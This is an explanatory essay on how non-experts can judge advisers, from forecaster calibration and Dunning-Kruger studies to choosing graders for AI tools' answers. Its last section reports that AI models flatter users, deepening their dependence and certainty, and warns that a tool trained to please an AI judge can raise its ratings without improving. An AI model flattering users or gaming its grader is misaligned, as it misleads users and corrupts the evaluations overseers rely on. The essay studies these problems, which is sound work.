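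People also cannot test every choice on themselves. A man who wonders whether a stretch relieves his stiff neck can toss a coin each morning to decide whether to do it, write down each evening how his neck feels, and after two months compare the days he stretched with the days he didn't. This works because he can stop stretching and any effect should wear off within a day. The woman with the knee problem cannot alternate between having had an operation and not having had one, so she has to rely on what happened to other people.

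She might look at what well-informed patients choose. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that an average person was a third more likely to have one of them than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier than average, so the difference does not prove that the extra operations were unnecessary, but it is a reason to ask the surgeon what he would advise his sister to do.

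### Forecasters who pass without knowing anything

A weather forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as he says they will. For example, it rains on 70 percent of the days for which he gives a 70 percent chance of rain. This seems like a good test for a novice, because she only has to count how often it rained.

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about tomorrow. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days in a certain town. Arthur forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day and is perfectly calibrated. Beth forecasts 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated. Only Beth's forecasts help someone decide when to hang out the washing. A doctor who tells everyone with a sore throat that they have a 90 percent chance of being well in a week may resemble Arthur. He is right about his patients as a group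 but may be unable to pick out the few who need treatment.

Arthur knows how often it rains in his town, but in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become well calibrated without knowing even that. In one fairly simple method, from later work on the same problem, he uses only multiples of 10 percent and records what happened after each forecast. If the record for some forecast is exactly right, he uses that forecast again. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring forecasts, say 40 and 50 percent, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one, because it cannot rain too seldom after a forecast of 0 or too often after a forecast of 100.

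He then chooses between 40 and 50 percent at random. If it rains, the record for 40 gets worse and the record for 50 gets better, and a dry day has the opposite effect. With suitable odds the errors roughly cancel, and in the long run he is close to calibrated. This works even if an enemy who knows his method controls the weather, as long as the enemy must choose each day's weather before the random draw.

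A novice might hope to catch him with a cleverer test. Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni, in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), proved that a large class of tests cannot do this. Their result applies if the forecaster knows the test in advance and the test meets two conditions:

- A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly pass, whatever they are.
- The decision to fail someone at any point depends only on the forecasts he has made so far and on what has happened so far.

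A forecaster who knows nothing can then also pass with high probability, whatever happens, by choosing his forecasts at random in the right way. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If he knew the probabilities nature was using, he could pass by stating them, so he has a good reply to every strategy nature might choose. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, then implies that a single random strategy does nearly as well against all of them.

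This result does not apply to some tests, but those tests require the forecaster to say what he would forecast in situations that have not arisen yet, such as his forecast for Friday if it rains on Thursday. Weather forecasters do not normally publish such answers.

The theorem shows that a suitable strategy exists, but finding it may take an enormous amount of calculation, which few quacks would attempt, so the theorem does not mean that every forecaster with a good record is a fraud. Arthur, who needed no mathematics to pass, provides the more practical lesson that an adviser can meet a fixed standard and still be useless, particularly if he knew the standard in advance.

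Arthur does much worse when the novice compares him with Beth. For each day, the novice can divide the probability Beth gave to what happened by the probability Arthur gave it, then multiply the daily ratios together. If Beth said 90 percent and Arthur said 30, the ratio is 3 if it rains. If it stays dry, the ratio is 1/7, because Beth gave a dry day a 10 percent chance and Arthur gave it 70. Over 40 typical days, with rain on 9 of the 10 days for which Beth said 90 percent and on 3 of the other 30, Beth's forecasts fit the weather about 92,000 times as well as Arthur's.

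Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that a test of this kind works in general. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, the test is very unlikely to favour the other, unless the other's forecasts were nearly as good on almost every day. An ignorant forecaster cannot reliably match an informed rival, even though he may be able to satisfy a fixed standard. If neither forecaster knows the true probabilities, the guarantee does not hold, and the winner may just be the luckier or less ignorant of the two.

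The comparison also needs many forecasts. Suppose the surgeon gives an 80 percent chance that the woman's knee will still lock after three months of exercises, and the physiotherapist gives 30 percent. If it still locks, the surgeon gave that outcome about 2.7 times the probability the physiotherapist did. That is some evidence in the surgeon's favor, but one knee is not enough to establish which of them forecasts better. A clinic that compared both forecasts with the outcomes for 100 patients would have a much better idea.

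### Who sets the test

Anyone can see an eclipse or a key on a leather thong, but some outcomes take knowledge to check. The researchers who tested the students' estimates needed the true distances between capitals, which somebody had to measure, and a physics exam needs an examiner who knows physics. In such cases, an outcome test still requires knowledge, but from whoever sets the test rather than from the novice.

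The result of such a test can depend heavily on who marks the answers. An examiner who shared the misconception in Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's misleading video about the golf ball would have marked its viewers' wrong answers as correct and concluded that the video was excellent. Random assignment and a large sample would have made the examiner more confident in that conclusion without correcting the error.

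Testing pupils still takes knowledge, but one good examiner can test the pupils of many teachers, so novices have to find one trustworthy examiner instead of judging every teacher. They should be suspicious if the examiner also sells the course. Some of the knowledge needed for a good test also applies to every subject. A person who understands why a trial needs a comparison group can ask whether there was one in a trial of knee treatments, fertiliser or spelling lessons.

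The user should have a say in what the test measures, because experts may care about different results than she does. A surgeon might judge an operation by how the joint looks on a scan, while the patient wants to be able to kneel in her garden. She does not need medical knowledge to say so, but she may need an expert to tell her that a treatment could relieve her pain this year and damage the joint later.

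A learner driver cannot judge whether an instructor teaches well, but she may be able to find out how many of his pupils pass the driving test. Only the examiner needs to know how to drive well. She should also ask whether the instructor turns away weak pupils, since that would raise his pass rate without any better teaching. A researcher could test whether examiners look for the right things by checking whether people who pass with few faults have fewer crashes than people who barely pass. The researcher would have to allow for how much and where they drive, but he could count the crashes without knowing how to drive.

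## Learning part of the subject first

Someone who has learned part of a subject may be able to use it to judge advice on the rest. After ten lessons, a learner driver still can't say how good her instructor is, but she would notice if he told her to change lanes without checking her mirrors. Goldman sets this kind of progress aside, but he accepts that there are degrees of novicehood and that some novices may know nearly as much as some experts.

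### The boy and the square

Hardly anyone is as ignorant as Meno's puzzle requires. A man who has lost his keys does not know where they are, but he knows what they look like and which door they open, so he will recognise them when he finds them.

Plato gives a better example later in the *Meno*. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and an area of four square feet. He asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that its area is 16 square feet when it should be 8. He tries three feet, gets 9, and admits that he does not know. Socrates then draws a square on the diagonal of the original one. It contains four triangles, each half the area of the original square, so its area is 8, and the boy agrees this is the answer.

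The boy could count and knew what "twice" means, which was enough for him to reject two wrong answers and accept a right one he would probably never have found alone. This explanation is simpler than Socrates' own, which is that the boy is remembering what his soul learned before birth. Socrates asked leading questions, but the boy did not have to trust him, because he could count the triangles himself.

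Most subjects are less convenient. The woman with the painful knee can count too, but she cannot find out by counting what torn cartilage does to a joint over ten years. She needs to know how much more she would have to learn.

### Marking other people's answers

Kruger and Dunning give a reason to think she would need to learn a lot in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They argue that in many subjects people need the same skills to do something well and to recognise when anyone has done it well. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and fail to see what is wrong with them. Their argument is close to Socrates' claim that only a doctor can recognise a doctor.

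Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar. On average, students in the bottom quarter did better than only about 12 percent of the others but thought they had done better than 62 percent.

One of the studies also examined how well students judged other people. A few weeks after 84 students took a 20-question grammar test, 17 of the lowest scorers and 19 of the highest came back to mark five other students' tests, which covered the whole range of results. The low scorers' marks were wrong by 17 questions in total across the five tests, and the high scorers' marks by 9. The marks correlated with the true scores at 0.37 for the low scorers and 0.66 for the high scorers.

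The students then looked at their own tests again. The low scorers had now seen better answers than their own, but they did not lower their opinion of themselves. The high scorers raised theirs, apparently because they had assumed everyone else found the test as easy as they did.

Even the low scorers seem to have known something about who was good at grammar, since the marks they gave were better than random. If scores and marks follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.37 means that they would pick the better of two tests about 62 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the high scorers. With only 36 students, the true figures could be quite different.

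In later work with Jeremy Cone, Dunning argued that people find it harder to recognise someone outstanding than someone incompetent. Suppose, for example, that Anna gets six out of ten yes-or-no questions right and then marks other people's answers against her own. She gives 6 to someone whose answers are all correct, because he agrees with her on six questions. She gives 4 to someone whose answers are all wrong, and 10 to someone who made the same four mistakes as she did. She correctly ranks the best person above the worst, but she ranks the one who shares her errors above both.

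Anna would do better if she marked only the six questions she had got right, but she doesn't know which six those are. Marking only those would give the perfect answers 6 out of 6 and the worst ones 0.

### Ten minutes of training in logic

Kruger and Dunning's last study suggests that people can sometimes learn enough very quickly. They gave 140 students ten logic problems. In one, the student sees four cards marked A, 7, B and 4 and is told that any card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. She has to say which cards to turn over to test this rule. The answer is A, which might have an even number on the back, and 4, which might have a vowel. Many people choose the 7, but it cannot break the rule whatever is on its other side.

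Students in the bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 of the ten problems but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of all the students then spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to test such rules, while the others did an unrelated task. Afterwards everyone went through their own answers and said which they thought were right.

| Students in the bottom quarter | With training | Without training |
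|---|---|---|
| Problems they thought they had solved, before and after | 5.3, then 1.0 | 5.8, then 6.3 |
| Own answers they correctly identified as right or wrong, out of 10 | 9.3 | 3.5 |

The training allowed people who had failed almost every problem to mark their own work nearly as accurately as the best students did. It did not simply make students less confident, since those in the top quarter raised their estimates afterward.

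These problems are unusually easy to teach, because one method solves all of them. A patient could not learn knee surgery from a ten-minute packet, but might learn one narrow part of the subject that quickly, such as how to tell whether a trial had a fair comparison group.

### How much of the effect is statistical

Critics have argued that the low scorers' overconfidence is largely a product of how researchers measure it. *Scientific American* points out that in another of the 1999 studies, a logic test with 20 questions, the bottom quarter got about 10 right and the top quarter about 17. Both groups guessed that they had got about 14. If everyone makes the same guess, the worst scorers will overestimate themselves and the best will underestimate themselves, even though neither group has more insight than the other.

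Luck on a short test adds to the pattern, and so do the limits of the scale, because a student who got almost nothing right can hardly underestimate her score. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) uses such limits to explain the effect. All this weakens the popular idea that ignorant people are especially bad at recognizing their own ignorance, but it doesn't explain why ten minutes of training changed the students' estimates.

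In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues designed a test that avoids some of these problems. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 puzzles to measure their skill and another 90 to measure everything else, so that luck on one set would not distort the results from the other. Participants rated their confidence after each of the 90 puzzles and estimated their overall result at the end. The weakest again overestimated their results the most, but they were less confident than the strongest on individual puzzles. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only by as much as one would expect given how little they could work out about the puzzles. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that low scores produced the overestimates, rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

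Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, reach a conclusion closer to the original one. They repeated the grammar and logic tests with about 3,500 people each and compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their scores. The results better fitted the model in which low scorers misjudge their individual answers more often than high scorers do, but the difference was small. In the grammar model, the chance of misjudging an answer fell from 45 percent for someone who got everything wrong to 35 percent for someone who got everything right. The researchers inferred these figures from people's estimates of their total scores and did not ask about each answer.

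The two studies disagree about why low scorers overestimate themselves, but both support the view that people who know less are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. McIntosh and colleagues find this unsurprising, because someone who lacks the information to solve a puzzle also lacks the information to check an answer to it. A patient choosing between two clinicians faces the same difficulty.

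### The confidence of beginners

People who know nothing about a subject often realise it. Kruger and Dunning say that most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people who knew little about politics generally admitted it.

The risk may be greater for someone who has just begun to learn. In *Overconfidence Among Beginners* (2018), Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning had people learn to diagnose invented "zombie" diseases from patients' symptoms. The participants were not overconfident at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy, because they had formed theories from very little evidence. Further cases corrected some of these theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy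 slowly improved.

A patient who has read about knees for one evening may be at the stage where her confidence exceeds her accuracy, so she shouldn't take feeling sure as a sign that she has learned enough. It would be safer to answer some questions she has not seen before and check her answers against a key.

### Talking about a field without practising it

A person can sometimes judge a subject without being able to practise it. Kruger and Dunning mention basketball coaches who understand the game but cannot dunk, and art appraisers who could not produce the calligraphy they assess. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans make a similar distinction within science, using the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk competently about a field without being able to do its work.

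They test for it with an imitation game based on Alan Turing's. A judge who has a particular ability sends written questions to two people, one who also has it and one who is pretending to. In experiments by Collins, Evans and their colleagues, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and the judges could not reliably pick them out. Judges with perfect pitch did pick out people pretending to have it. The likely reason is that colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colours, while few people have heard much talk about perfect pitch.

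Collins also took the test. He had spent about 30 years studying physicists who look for gravitational waves, and he and one of the physicists answered the same technical questions. Of nine researchers in the field who compared the answers, seven could not tell which were the physicist's, and two thought Collins's answers were the physicist's.

These results suggest that a person can understand a field by talking to those who work in it, though this took Collins decades. They also give a patient another reason to be wary of advisers who talk well, since a colour-blind man who won the imitation game would still fail the test with the red and green balls.

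### Checking an adviser in a part one knows

The woman with the knee problem can test her advisers without learning enough to pass as a surgeon. She can learn one small part of the subject well, check whether they get it right, and use the result to decide how far to trust them on the rest. Goldman describes how scientists do this with their colleagues. In what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration, a scientist judges a colleague by comparing the colleague's views with his own. In indirect calibration, he relies on the views of other scientists whom he has already judged this way. A novice can do neither, but learning a small part of the subject would give her some views to start from.

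1. She chooses a part that has settled answers and is relevant to her decision, such as what a scan can show about a painful knee.
2. She learns it from a source unconnected with either clinician. A textbook might teach her that many middle-aged people have torn cartilage and no pain, so a tear on a scan may not be what hurts.
3. She tests herself on new questions and keeps only those she can answer reliably.
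4. She writes down her answers before she sees the surgeon, so that he cannot influence them. She then asks him, for example, whether the tear could have been there before the pain started.
5. If he disagrees with her, she checks a further source before she counts it against him. He may know about an exception that the textbook left out.

Suppose half of all advisers are good and answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the other half are poor and answer 60 percent correctly. She asks one adviser five questions, and he agrees with her on all of them. The table shows how likely it is that he is good. Every row except the last assumes that his mistakes are independent of hers.

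| Where her own answers come from | Probability that he is good |
|---|---|
| A perfect answer key | 88% |
| An independent source that is right 90% of the time | 85% |
| Hasty reading that leaves her right 60% of the time | 63% |
| The adviser himself | 50% |

An independent source can be useful even if it is imperfect. Hasty reading helps much less, which is a reason to learn a small part of the subject thoroughly instead of skimming all of it.

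The method assumes that an adviser who is good at the part she checks is also good at the rest. If good and poor advisers all know what a scan can show, a correct answer won't help her tell them apart. So she needs questions that poor advisers often get wrong, which are harder to find than questions with settled answers. She could look for mistakes that a textbook describes as common among clinicians.

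The novelist Michael Crichton complained that newspaper readers ignore this kind of evidence. They notice that an article about their own subject is full of mistakes, then turn the page and believe the next article. He called this Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Believing the next article is less foolish than he suggests if a different journalist wrote it, but the mistakes in the first should at least lower readers' trust in the paper's editors.

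Even one person's skill in part of a subject may not extend to the rest of it. Levy argues that it takes expertise to judge how well skills in one field transfer to another. A surgeon may read scans very well and know little about exercise, so his answers about scans are better evidence that he is right about the tear than that he is right about the physiotherapist's plan. The woman can reduce this problem by checking a part of the subject close to the point the clinicians disagree on, but she may need one of them to tell her which parts are close.

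### When the adviser is also the teacher

The check becomes circular if she learned about scans from the surgeon's own leaflet, because he will agree with it whether it is right or wrong. Learning from the adviser is still useful if she can test the lesson against something he does not control. Socrates taught the boy about the diagonal, but the boy could check the lesson by counting the triangles. If the physiotherapist explains that an exercise should make her thigh stronger within six weeks, she can see whether she gets out of a low chair more easily by then. This tests only what he said about strength, and she might have improved anyway, but it is better evidence than his agreement with his own teaching.

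Agreement between an adviser and an independent source is informative because the source could have disagreed. However, a surgeon who trained with a textbook or with its authors can share its mistakes. The woman also has to decide which textbook to trust. This is usually easier than choosing between the clinicians, because the authors earn nothing from her operation and wrote the book without knowing whom she would use it to check. She should not learn only from the physiotherapist, because she would then count every disagreement between the two against the surgeon, even when the surgeon is right.

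## Choosing who grades an AI tool's explanations and advice

The woman with the painful knee can check an AI tool the way she checks the surgeon, by asking it about scans and comparing its answer with her textbook. A hospital that wants to offer the tool to thousands of patients has far more answers to check and must decide who will grade them. It can ask the patients, pay clinicians, or use an AI judge, a language model that grades the output of another model or a person.

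Companies that develop these tools must also choose a grader. A bad one does extra damage in their case because they also use the grades in training. If the grader gives long answers higher grades, the next version of the tool will write longer ones.

### What users reward

Only the patient knows whether she understood an answer, whether it suits her life, and what she did after reading it. Collecting her rating also costs the hospital almost nothing. But a single rating mixes what she knows with what she cannot judge, as student ratings of teachers do.

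Long explanations can mislead users. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from AI models and asked how likely each was to be correct. People trusted an answer more when it came with a longer explanation, although it was no more likely to be correct. People's estimates improved when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how confident the model was.

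Inaccurate medical advice can also seem trustworthy. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues had 300 people evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health service had written some of the answers, and an AI model had written the others. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The participants could not reliably tell the AI answers from the doctors', and they rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'.

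An explanation may satisfy people even if it contains nothing useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which users found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. It also cites a 2021 study in which explanations made people accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations without improving the results people and the system achieved together.

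Users also like advice that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with AI models. Those who talked to a flattering model became more certain they were right and less willing to make peace, but they rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A friend who heard about the quarrel might have rated the same advice much lower.

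In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the new version flattered people. The company later said it had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery.

The hospital can get better information from the same patients by asking what they intend to do. If a patient writes that she will take a double dose tomorrow because she missed one today, the answer misled her, even if she gave it five stars.

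### Specialists and people who stand in for them

A clinician can spot a dangerous dose that a patient would not question. But clinicians are expensive, so researchers sometimes settle for graders whose work is only loosely related to the subject.

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 161 paid participants from the website Prolific to compare replies to 50 posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each post had two popular comments from forum members and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the participants did not know who had written which. They preferred the AI replies, and by a wider margin when asked which advice would do the most good over the next few months.

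Kumar and colleagues call these participants experts but admit that they "may not technically be". The researchers accepted anyone who reported working as a teacher, in human resources, or as a coach, counsellor, nutritionist, personal trainer or something similar. Such people may well give sensible advice about getting up earlier, but the researchers did not test whether they judged such advice better than other people would. The participants also had to imagine the long-term benefit, since nobody followed the advice.

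Length may explain part of their preference. In a follow-up with 49 new raters, an AI model revised the top forum comments and GPT-4o's replies in two ways. Raters ranked the forum comments first of the four versions overall when the model had found and filled gaps in them, which raised their average length from 113 words to 317. The comments came last when the model made only the changes that participants in the first study had asked for, which left them at about 120 words. The longer comments may have been better because the model had filled real gaps, but the study cannot separate this from a preference for long answers. When asked about long-term benefit, the raters ranked both versions of GPT-4o's replies above the long forum comments.

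There is better evidence on how much experienced graders agree. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had student tutors grade replies to children's mistakes in maths. Six tutors graded each reply from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human-sounding it was. The reliability of their overall grades, where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for one set of 20 replies and 0.77 for the other. They agreed less about how human a reply sounded (0.64 and 0.58).

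These figures are for the average of six tutors' grades. The standard formula for averaging implies that one tutor's grades would have a reliability of only about 0.4. If a hospital asks a single clinician to grade the tool, the grades may therefore reflect the clinician as much as the tool. Cho and colleagues paid each tutor $1.50 per reply, so six grades cost $9. At that price, grading 3,000 answers would cost $27,000, and clinicians charge much more than students.

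Graders who agree with one another can still misjudge users, as the algebra teachers did when they predicted which problems pupils would find hard. A clinician who reads "weight-bearing as tolerated" every day may not notice that the patient has no idea how much weight that is. Specialists and users may also want different things. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 students, many of whom said they would rather tell a personal problem to a friendly or ordinary chatbot than to one that acted as a coach.

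Specialists also find it hard to explain how they judge. Cho and colleagues gave beginners steps for replying to a child's mistake. Some got steps that expert teachers had described in interviews, and others got steps that GPT-4o had worked out from conversations that included the experts' replies. The beginners given GPT-4o's steps scored closer to the experts. If this is typical, a hospital may get more from clinicians by having them grade real answers than by asking them to write a checklist for others to use.

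### Whether an AI judge can grade what it could not answer

An AI judge can grade thousands of answers overnight at a small fraction of these prices, but it may also lack knowledge of the subject. Without help, it can do what Anna did and give full marks to answers that share its mistakes.

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Michael Krumdick and colleagues had people check 1,200 AI answers for correctness and found that AI judges were much worse at grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves. A good average can hide this. If a judge agrees with specialists on 95 percent of the 80 questions it can answer and 55 percent of the 20 it can't, it agrees with them on 87 percent overall. Yet it does little better than a coin toss on the questions it can't answer, which are where the hospital most needs it.

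Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a reference answer, one already established as correct. A weaker judge with good reference answers agreed with people more often than a stronger judge with AI-written ones. A judge can do without a reference if checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, it can check proposed factors of 8,633 by multiplying them.

An AI judge grades short factual answers very well when it has the correct answers to compare them with. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), such a judge agreed with a human grader 98.0 percent of the time on questions with one answer and 99.3 percent on questions with several. The judge mainly had to recognise the same answer in different words.

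However, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that AI judges often failed to follow a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. The researchers created these contradictions by swapping in different answers, so the judges were arguably right to resist. But if a regulator lowered the maximum dose of a medicine last month, a judge with the same habit could rely on the old limit and mark a correct answer wrong, even with the new limit in its reference.

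Long answers are harder because two good ones can differ in almost every sentence. Law exams provide most of the evidence here:

- Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered AI models in the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models did well on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part. AI judges often disagreed with the official examiners' grades.
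- *GreekBarBench* (2025) gives its AI judge a separate marking guide for each question in the Greek bar exam, because grading by people would cost too much. Its developers warn that even this cannot guarantee grades like an expert's.
- *BriefMe* (2025), on American legal briefs, is more favourable. Its researchers collected ratings of the grades themselves. On one task the AI judge's grades averaged 4.6 out of 5, while the human assessors' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. The researchers describe their comparisons with human experts as small.

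*BenGER* (2026), on German law, suggests that such different results may depend partly on whether a person or an AI model wrote the work being graded. Its six AI judges agreed with one another on how to rank solutions about as well as human reviewers did. The researchers also tested whether a judge could replace a reviewer, by checking whether it agreed with the remaining reviewers about as well as that reviewer did. The judge passed this test for 60 percent of the reviewers when people had written the solutions, but for none of them when AI models had.

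The samples were too small to show that any judge could replace even half of the reviewers. Still, a hospital should not assume that an AI judge that grades students' essays well will also grade a chatbot's answers well. AI answers tend to be fluent and well organised even when they are wrong, so a grader cannot rely on clumsy writing as a sign of error.

### True reasons that do not help

A family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone is enough for a refusal. A small AI model explains the refusal by naming only the assets and citing the right regulation. The family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, but the agency refuses because of the home.

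*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses this case to separate two qualities that graders easily confuse: whether an explanation is true and whether acting on it works. Here the explanation is true, but acting on it does not get the family a home. An explanation passes the paper's test if changing only the facts it names, and not the request itself, could get the request approved. A computer program that contains the rules can work this out exactly, so the test does not depend on anyone's opinion.

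When a refusal has several reasons and each would justify it alone, the explanation has to name at least one changeable fact from each reason. Naming a single reason works only if it shares a fact with all the others, so that one change can remove them all. Arunkumar V programmed seven sets of rules, covering access to computer systems, food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the sets, naming any one true reason was not enough for at least 95 percent of the refusals that had two or more.

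Twenty AI models then explained refusals of this kind. The five most advanced passed in 92 to 99 percent of cases, and the 11 smallest passed in 23 to 70 percent. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37 percent would still have left the person with a refusal.

Three AI judges each graded 2,800 of the explanations. They saw the case, the rules and the decision, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether its reasons were true, whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts it named, and how good it was overall. The last three columns of the table show how often a judge would rate an explanation that passed the test higher than one that failed, counting a tie as half, so random ratings would score 50 percent.

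| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correctness | Correctness rating | Outcome rating | Overall quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 62% | 97% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 57% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 56% | 67% | 84% |

The correctness ratings were nearly useless for finding explanations that worked, largely because a reason can be true without being sufficient. Even a perfect judge of truth would have approved the housing letter. The judges also seem to have been lenient. Their correctness ratings had little to do with whether an explanation named a reason that the rules had triggered.

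Two of the three judges did much better when asked about the outcome, while the weakest did better when asked how good the explanation was. But the judges rated quality right after considering the outcome, which probably helped their quality ratings. When GPT-6 Luna answered each question separately on a sample of 700 explanations, its quality rating fell from 94 to 89 percent, while its outcome rating stayed at about 97.

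Qwen3.8-27B was also the worst of the three at writing such explanations, with 77 percent passing, compared with 92 percent for GPT-6 Luna and 97 percent for Gemma-4-31B. Three judges are too few to establish a pattern, though the result fits what Krumdick and colleagues found. Without the program, nobody would have known which judge to trust.

The test is lenient, because an explanation can pass without saying which change would work. When three of the smaller models specified what to change, following their advice exactly succeeded in only 59 to 64 percent of the cases that had passed the test.

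The judges also had the advantage of being able to work out the outcome from the rules in front of them. Medical judges can't do this, because no set of rules determines whether three months of exercises will stop a knee from locking. An AI judge that answers this question is making a medical forecast, and the hospital needs results from real patients to know whether such forecasts are accurate.

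An applicant can use the idea without an AI judge by asking the agency whether the letter lists every reason for the refusal, and whether her application would succeed if she fixed the problems it lists.

### AI models in place of ordinary readers

Some researchers have AI models stand in for the person reading an explanation. Lukassen and colleagues did this to find out whether well-written explanations help with decisions. A program forecast a French household's electricity use for 60 separate weeks, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained each forecast in a few sentences. The same two models then acted as readers and tried to use the explanations. In an earlier study, AI models had graded explanations of this kind between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence.

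In the first of five tasks, the readers estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 42 percent of the time when they saw the figures behind the forecast and the program's usual errors, and 39 percent when they also saw a written explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, and in one they seemed to make the readers worse at noticing unreliable forecasts.

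This is a reason not to treat a high quality score as proof of usefulness, but it is weaker evidence about people. The explanations put numbers into words for readers who cannot interpret them. An AI model can interpret the numbers, so it has little to gain from the words. The first task may also have been too hard for any explanation to help. A reader who always chose the second range would have been right in 29 of the 60 weeks (48 percent), more often than the AI readers were with any combination of information.

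*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with people and got a more encouraging result. GPT-5.4 rated explanations of computer predictions from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and how much they helped someone take the right next step. Forty-eight people also rated six explanations of one case, about whether a customer would leave a phone company. Across the eight qualities and the four explanations that were only text, GPT-5.4's average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.69.

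The correlation combines agreement about which qualities the explanations have with agreement about which explanations are better on each quality. It would be high if people and GPT-5.4 both gave every explanation good marks for clarity and poor marks for revealing how the program worked, even if they disagreed about which explanation was clearest. For helping with the next step, GPT-5.4 tended to give higher ratings to the explanations that people rated lower. With only four explanations, this may be chance, but it gives little reason to let GPT-5.4 judge that quality alone.

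GPT-5.4 also rated how closely each explanation reflected the program's real reasoning, although it could not run the program. One way to check this is to remove the facts that an explanation lists as most important and see how much the prediction changes. The AI ratings had almost no correlation with the results of this check (−0.13). They agreed much better with measures of whether an explanation stayed the same after small changes to the case, but an explanation can stay the same and still be wrong.

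The method is attractive because it scales. People received £6.50 each for rating six explanations. At that rate, the 17,252 sets of ratings that GPT-5.4 produced would have cost nearly £19,000. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using AI ratings to decide which explanations people should examine more closely, which seems reasonable for clarity. When they had GPT-5.4 answer as an end user without technical knowledge, it gave lower marks for simplicity and clarity. But a model playing a beginner can still interpret the technical terms, so it may miss the places where a real beginner gets lost.

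### Matching the grader to the quality

The hospital does not have to choose one grader for everything. It can divide the work by what each grader is able to observe.

| Quality | Who should grade it | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Several specialists for a sample; an AI judge for the rest | A reference answer or the relevant rules |
| Completeness | Specialists who know the user's case; an AI judge with their list | A list of what the answer has to mention |
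| Fit to the user's case | The user, with a specialist for technical matters | Questions about time, money, equipment and other conditions |
| Comprehensibility | People who resemble the users | A task, such as writing down what they would do next |
| Effect on learning or action | A program if exact rules decide the outcome; otherwise a trial with real users | A definition of success that the tool's developers cannot change afterwards |
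| Candour about uncertainty | A specialist for one answer; anyone who can count for many | A record of how sure the tool was and how often it was right |

Whoever does the grading, a few precautions make the grades more trustworthy:

1. Ask about the quality that matters. A housing agency that wants to know whether its letters work should ask whether the applicant would succeed after following them, because a question about correctness will pass letters that leave out a second reason.
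2. Test the grader on faults planted in advance. The agency can take 50 complete letters and make a copy of each with one reason missing. If an AI judge gives 4 or 5 points to 85 percent of both kinds, its ratings are worthless for this purpose, however sensible its comments sound.
3. Use answers from the tool itself in this test, since a judge that does well on human writing may do badly on AI writing.
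4. Hide who wrote each answer, and compare answers of similar length. If the longer answer nearly always wins, have someone cut it to the length of the other and ask again.
5. Keep one grader out of training. If the developers train the tool to please an AI judge, that judge's ratings will rise whether or not the answers improve. The hospital should then rely on specialists whose grades the developers have never used, and it should give them new questions each time.

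## Planning a trial of an AI tutor or adviser, with a worked example

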